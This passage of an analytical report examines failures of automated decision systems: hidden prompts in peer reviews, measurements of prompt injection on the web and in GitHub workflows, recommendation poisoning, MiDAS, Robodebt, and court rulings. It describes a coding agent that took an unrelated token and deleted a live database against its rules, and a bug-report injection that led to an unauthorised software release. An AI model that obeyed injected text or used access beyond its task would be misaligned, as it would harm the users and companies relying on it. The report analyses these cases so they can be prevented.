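The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, a total that includes reviews by people who were allowed to use models. The rate among people who had promised not to use them must be higher, but Agarwal and colleagues don't say how many reviews that group wrote. The method also misses anyone who noticed the hidden text or rewrote the model's answer. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate was 80%, correcting for models that ignored it would raise the total to about 1,000 reviews, but there is no similar correction for reviewers who removed the instruction or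 rewrote the answer.

The same 795 reviews are unusually direct evidence that hidden text works outside a laboratory. In each case a model followed an instruction in a document, and a person passed on the result without noticing, treating at least part of the model's output as ready to use. The phrases were harmless, though, and a reviewer might have been more suspicious of lavish praise for a weak paper.

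NeurIPS adopted the hidden-prompt method later in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The NeurIPS organisers would not discuss the details. One reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, so the method can cause wrong decisions. A third conference, ICLR, uses software that detects AI-written text, but only to select papers and reviews for people to examine, because such software wrongly flags some human-written text.

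Detectors of this kind can at least show a trend. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) classified reviews from ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications* between 2022 and 2025. At ICLR, the share classified as AI-generated was practically zero in 2022 and 2023 and then rose. Few reviewers were using chatbots in those first two years, so the results also provide a rough check for false alarms. But the classifier examines only the wording, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who asked a model to improve the English from one who handed over the decision by asking it whether to accept the paper.

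### Web pages and recommendations

Researchers can measure how common hidden instructions are on the public web because anyone can scan it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After removing tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million.

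To learn what the instructions were for, they added cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

| Purpose of the instruction | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
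| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some instances have more than one purpose. Many come from site owners who don't want AI companies to copy their pages, so calling all 15,387 instances "attacks" would be misleading. Only 48 promote a job candidate.

In the hireEZ resumes, 7 in 10,000 contained instructions to a model, nearly ninety times the rate on web pages. The two studies searched in different ways, so the ratio is rough, but a large difference makes sense. An applicant has good reason to think that a model will read the resume and that a decision depends on it, while most people who publish web pages have nothing comparable to gain. The web scan would also miss plain hidden keywords, the main form in resumes.

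Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing the instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received only the page's plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials used real instructions but not real products, so they give only an indication of the effect on deployed assistants.

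Google ran a similar scan and found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners.

Businesses have more to gain when a model recommends products. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The prompt was typically attached to a button that offered to summarise a web page. The companies were ordinary businesses, including one that sells security products. Microsoft doesn't report how many links it examined, how many people clicked, or whether the prompts changed any recommendations.

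The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as "over 50". The database labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, and the model seems to have confused prompts with companies. Anyone relying on this entry would overstate the number of companies by at least 60%. Incident databases also include only events that somebody noticed and wrote about, so a rise in entries may reflect more failures, more use of AI or more journalists covering the subject.

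Researchers have also tested commercial recommendations using pages they set up themselves. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulated text raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The experiment shows that commercial systems were vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how many merchants exploit them. Rankings can also be skewed without manipulation. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that commercial AI search engines significantly favour well-known brands.

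### Model outputs that trigger scripts

The measurement closest to this subject comes from software development. GitHub Actions runs a project's scripts automatically in response to events, such as a user reporting a bug. Some of these automated workflows now include a language model. In one workflow from OpenAI's Codex project, a model read each bug report and chose labels, which a script applied.

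*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 workflows that use AI, from 10,792 projects. The study used software to trace whether an outsider's text could reach a model and then influence an action. The software flagged 519 workflows, and manual review confirmed that 496 were exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows examined. In 419 of the 496, the outsider could influence the model's output, which a later script treated as authoritative.

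Four existing scanners found at most 78 of the 496 cases, mainly because they stop following the data once it enters the prompt. The comparison favours the new tool because it includes only cases that tool found. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, and found 13 real vulnerabilities that their own tool had missed.

In 391 cases an attacker could change something on GitHub, which might be only a label or a comment, and in 307 the path led to commands or other tools. Another 362 workflows had a similar path but blocked it, usually with a setting that lets only trusted users start the model. The researchers did not look for actual attacks, so the 3.7% is a rate of exposure.

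They could count these openings because the workflows are public. To study refund and payment systems, which aren't public, outsiders would have to ask the companies that run them, and the answers would be hard to interpret. A company could say that it "uses AI in decisions" whether its code acts on a score directly or a clerk reads the score first. It also can't report errors it never noticed. When the refund shop pays a false claim that scored 0.93, its records show a satisfied customer, and it could honestly tell a surveyor that the model is almost never wrong. The survey's funding could also bias the results, since a seller of monitoring software benefits from alarming answers.

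### Moderation and the missing comparison

Social media platforms learn about some of their errors from user complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts these reversals at about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested.

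The 30% is not the error rate of moderation. People are more likely to contest a decision they think is wrong, which pushes the figure up, but many people affected by a wrong decision never complain. The contested decisions also exclude posts that should have been removed but stayed up. The figure combines decisions by software with decisions by people.

Automated decisions are difficult to separate from human ones. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that, according to the platforms' own reports, TikTok's moderation is mostly automated and X's is almost entirely manual. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but classified none of their individual decisions as fully automated.

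According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the law currently requires platforms to publish their automated systems' accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", along with the method of calculation. A platform can estimate precision by having people recheck a sample of removed posts. To estimate recall, it would also have to check posts that it left up, because those include the ones the system missed.

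Independent checks depend on what platforms provide. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of the Appeals Centre, which settles disputes between users and platforms, states that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases, the platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in question. Without that content, reviewers can't tell whether the suspension was right.

Knowing the software's exact error rate would not be enough to tell whether automation had made decisions worse, because human moderators, recruiters and refund clerks also make mistakes. Comparing TikTok with X wouldn't settle this, since the two have different users and rules. A fair comparison would give the same random sample of cases to the model and to the people it replaced, then check both sets of decisions against evidence that neither had seen. For the refund shop, that evidence would come from inspecting the returned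 goods.

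## Incidents, inquiries and court rulings

Michigan has carried out part of such a check, but only after its system had done a lot of damage. In 2016 and 2017, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed tens of thousands of fraud findings that its computer system, MiDAS, had helped to make, and reversed most of them. Failures are rarely documented this fully, and usually the only record is a victim's account, a company's statement, or a judgment about one person. But even these can show how a wrong output led to a seized tax refund or a deleted database.

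### Michigan's fraud findings

According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, and some of the cases it decided dated back to 2007. Its output was a finding that someone had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. One major fault was that it averaged wages over a whole quarter, the period for which employers reported them, although eligibility for benefits depends on the weeks a person worked. For example, someone might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Averaging the $6,500 over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the person appears to have held and hidden a job throughout the eight weeks on benefits.

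The agency used the findings to demand repayment with penalties and interest, and to take people's wages and tax refunds. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes one such case. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015, after reviewing the information he had sent, it declared its findings void and later returned the money.

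The agency could accuse someone of fraud without anyone obtaining week-by-week wages or evidence of intent, and the accused often had no real chance to object. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 inadequate, which kept people from appealing in time. The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Like the reversal rate for contested moderation decisions, that figure is weak evidence about people who never appealed. The agency's later reviews are better evidence because they included such people.

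| Review | Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partial review, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Second partial review, May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% reversal rate reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covers only the first batch of cases, for which Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports 20,965 reversals. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) puts the rate for the completed review at 85%.

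The agency says that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had collected benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. The reversals don't mean that 85% of the accused had received the right amount. If that is right, MiDAS often detected a real overpayment and then wrongly labeled it as fraud. An overpayment may justify asking for the money back, but the agency was also imposing fraud penalties.

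The agency had an interest in presenting its errors this way, and its own figures from three months earlier suggest a less favourable explanation. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to quarterly averaging, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often did not, so in many cases nobody established whether the claimant had been overpaid.

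MiDAS sent investigators only some of its cases. Those may have been the stronger ones, which could explain why the last two rows of the table show an error rate about half as high when an investigator was involved. Even then, the agency had to reverse 44% of the findings, which fits the experiments in which reviewers accepted wrong suggestions. Because fraud is rare, any detector is likely to make some false accusations, but MiDAS's averaging also created false evidence against people who had reported their work honestly.

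By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. For this ruling, the court assumed that the claimants' allegations were true. Three months later, the state settled for $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS began deciding cases on its own.

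### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, used income averaging rather than a learned model. It is still relevant here because its central mistake was treating an uncertain signal as proof, which a more accurate signal would not by itself have corrected.

A Royal Commission investigated the Robodebt scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of its report. Software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people on benefits had declared. If the two differed, the person had to explain why online. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then calculated a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too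 high for the benefit paid. By law, entitlement depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

The government collected the debts by cutting current benefits, hiring debt collectors and taking tax refunds, and it could add a 10% penalty. Before Robodebt, it had compared the same two sets of records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to examine. The officer would contact the person and, if necessary, get detailed pay records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the government planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly without officers, and most of the expected savings depended on this change.

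That left the recipients as the only check. They had to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Some of those who did go online made things worse for themselves by confirming the employer's total for the year, not knowing that the system would average it. The software then used the annual figure as evidence about each fortnight, an example of what Xia and colleagues call object drift. By January 27, 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

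The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Those figures cover every debt that relied on averaging, so they don't show how many people owed nothing. The Commission also describes people driven to despair by the demands, and in early 2017 the press reported a young man's suicide.

Unlike many automated errors, this one came to light quickly. A department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not be lawful, and newspapers were reporting many wrong debts within four months of the full launch in September 2016. But the scheme continued for almost three more years. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging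 couldn't prove them, but the tribunal didn't publish those decisions. The department corrected those cases one by one and kept averaging everyone else's income. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to settle a court case it expected to lose.

An appeals process can work properly for each person who uses it and still fail to fix the system. Every debt came from the same rule, so one well-reasoned decision against averaging was evidence about hundreds of thousands of other debts. Someone needed to be responsible for noticing this and to have the power to stop the software.

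The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The overview also describes officials dishonestly colluding to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis, and more human involvement of that kind would not have helped. The commission's 57 recommendations included plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear route to review, publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit such systems. An independent member of parliament introduced a bill with mandatory safeguards in September 2026, and it was still before parliament at that time, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

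### The PocketOS deletion

MiDAS and Robodebt made the same kind of error many times, but an AI agent can do serious harm with a single action. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental businesses. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab published another for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

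The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file and used it to request the deletion of a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. Railway's API checked that the token was genuine and deleted the volume immediately, and the whole incident took about nine seconds.

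The model's error and its permissions were separate causes of the database deletion. Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something else. The agent also broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. The token it used allowed access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Deletions through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours and could be undone until then, but deletions through the API were immediate. A narrower token or the same 48-hour delay would have saved the database even if the agent had made the same mistake. Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, limits the damage from such mistakes without relying on the model to follow its rules.

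PocketOS discovered the deletion right away because its entire database was gone. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports 30 hours of chaos. The backups also appeared to be gone, but Railway recovered the data and has since added a 48-hour delay to its API.

The agent afterwards wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the principles it had violated. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation from the record of the conversation, whatever caused the action. An investigator who accepts it without checking is relying on another unverified output. The token's permissions and the host's logs are more reliable.

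### A bug report that led to an unauthorised release

The PocketOS case did not involve an outsider trying to cause harm, but an incident at Cline, which makes a widely used coding agent, did. Wang, Hou and colleagues counted automated workflows on GitHub that an outsider could exploit, without looking for actual attacks. Cline had such a workflow, in which a language model read and sorted new bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could write a report, and the model could run commands while sorting them.

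The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it to Cline at the start of January 2026. After receiving no useful response, Khan published the finding on February 9. Cline then quickly removed the workflow but failed to cancel one of the credentials at risk. On February 17, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available, and it installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on their computers without their permission. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the harm was much smaller than it could have been.

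The model mistakenly treated text in a bug report as an instruction. The developers also erred by letting a model that reads strangers' messages run commands where an attacker could reach the credentials for publishing software. Sorting bug reports doesn't require running commands or having access to those credentials. If the model had only been able to choose from a fixed list of labels, the worst result would have been a wrongly labelled report.

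### What gets into the record

The public record of an event can be wrong in important details. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another entry with an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss, but Railway had off-site backups and restored the data. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* more cautiously describes the deletion as reported, but it too relies on press coverage.

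More importantly, such records can't show how common these failures are. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of times agents held a powerful token and did nothing harmful with it, and no database collects that. Even the unusually thorough Michigan review gives a rate for only one system, MiDAS, and only for the people MiDAS accused. It can't show how many fraudulent claims MiDAS missed, and nothing justifies applying its 85% rate to an agency that uses a different system.

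The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. All four of these visibly harmed people who had a reason to complain, unlike a customer the refund shop pays by mistake. Incident databases rarely record when a delay or a spending limit stopped a bad action. A collection of cases can prove that a kind of failure happens and show which checks would have stopped it, but it can't show whether that failure is becoming more common.

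### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), rejecting a version of the argument that a company that produces scores decides nothing because its customers choose what to do with them. SCHUFA, a German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description and treated the details as a trade secret.

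The outcome of the case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR. The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

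The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because the bank would usually be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

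This is close to the idea of an authoritative signal, because what matters is how the recipient uses the output. Adding a clerk at the bank therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The court gave no threshold for "draws strongly", and a low rate of overruled scores doesn't settle the question by itself. Staff might defer to the score, or they might examine other evidence and usually reach the same conclusion. A regulator would have to find out what the staff looked at and whether it ever changed the result.

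In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can find out about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from the person's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be.

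If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to the regulator or court, which then balances the two sides' interests. The required explanation is fairly easy to produce for a scoring formula with a few inputs. It is harder for a language model given a customer's whole letter, because a reason the model generates afterwards may not describe the procedure it actually followed. Changing one detail in the letter and running the model again would be better evidence if the model gives stable answers, though neither method shows that the original decision was correct.

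### A chatbot's promise

Members of the public sometimes use model outputs directly. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. No person or system had checked the chatbot's reply against the policy before Moffatt saw it, although the reply included a link to a page that stated the rule.

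In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The tribunal summarised Air Canada's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a "remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

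The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal had no information about what kind of chatbot the airline used, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the kind. It asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and the airline hadn't shown that it had. A company that could show careful testing might do better under this standard, although it would still have published a false statement.

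### The rules in force in December 2026

In the EU, the GDPR remains the main law on automated decisions about people. Its Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data, including processing by simple rules. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on July 1 that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, and that disagreement had delayed a vote.

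The AI Act is only partly in effect. A regulation amending it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the changes new prohibited uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. The regulation also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which explains that lawmakers wanted the technical standards to be ready first. The postponed duties include the requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems, so companies can't yet violate that requirement.

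When those duties apply, they may not cover a scheme like Robodebt. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. The GDPR would still apply to a similar scheme in Europe. Two agencies could therefore make the same mistake, with the same effect on people, but have different duties under the Act because only one used a learned model.

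The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but several older laws apply whatever technology a company uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies to tell people when a consumer report contributed to a refusal, and lets people dispute mistakes in the report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about what an AI product can do.

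States have added their own rules. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted regulations that give people notice of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and in some cases a right to opt out. Compliance is required by January 1, 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more useful than "draws strongly" because it specifies what the reviewer has to do. A clerk who approves every refund scored above 0.8 without opening the file would fail it.

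### Whether "the AI did it" explains anything

Each of these companies could describe what happened as a computer's mistake. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that such descriptions hide the decisions of the people who built and deployed the system. Someone chose the model, connected it to tools, gave it credentials and decided which actions needed approval. When an agent that should only draft a reply to a complaint sends private data to a customer, the cause may be that the request was vague, that the company connected the agent to outgoing email, or that a developer configured it to send without confirmation. Saying that the agent "went rogue" doesn't identify which of these happened, so it doesn't help anyone prevent the next failure.

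In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, researcher Nataliya Ilyushina says Robodebt was a failure of people's judgment about the limits of the machine. In Michigan, the share of jobless people who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% after the state restricted eligibility and then introduced MiDAS. Steve Gray, who exposed the system's faults as an advocate for claimants and later ran the state's unemployment agency, told Bridge Michigan that this was "baked into the system". The new eligibility laws and the software both contributed to the drop, so it doesn't prove that anyone designed MiDAS to deny valid claims, but it is a reason to examine the policy along with the code.

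FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson takes a similar view. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, audit trails later showed it had followed instructions. His remarks are not law, and they don't quite fit PocketOS, where the agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded the access it had.

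Companies can reply that they could not have foreseen some failures. Crane writes that PocketOS did not know how much its token could do, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make this obvious. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would respond to a credential problem by deleting a database. At Cline, the workflow that sorted bug reports was separate from the one that published software, and many developers would have assumed the separation was enough.

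This reply is only partly convincing, because a company can limit the damage without predicting the particular mistake. Railway already delayed deletions on its website, presumably because people sometimes delete the wrong thing, and its API documentation warned that deletion was permanent. Another customer lost data on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and in the support thread about that loss, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explains that the API bypasses the delay. So Railway knew about the missing safeguard, even if it couldn't foresee how an agent would make it necessary. PocketOS has a better case, since a small company can't easily discover a permission that its supplier describes poorly.

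What a company could have foreseen also changes over time. Cline might reasonably have overlooked the weakness in December 2025, but not after Khan reported it. The Australian government's own lawyers warned it before Robodebt began, and it received thousands of complaints soon afterwards.

In a 2024 dissent that Brinsa describes, Ferguson argued that the provider of a tool with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool to break the law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence, but generally excuses them if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would not cover a danger described in the manufacturer's own documentation.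 The directive would not have helped PocketOS anyway, because it compensates individuals and excludes data used for business.
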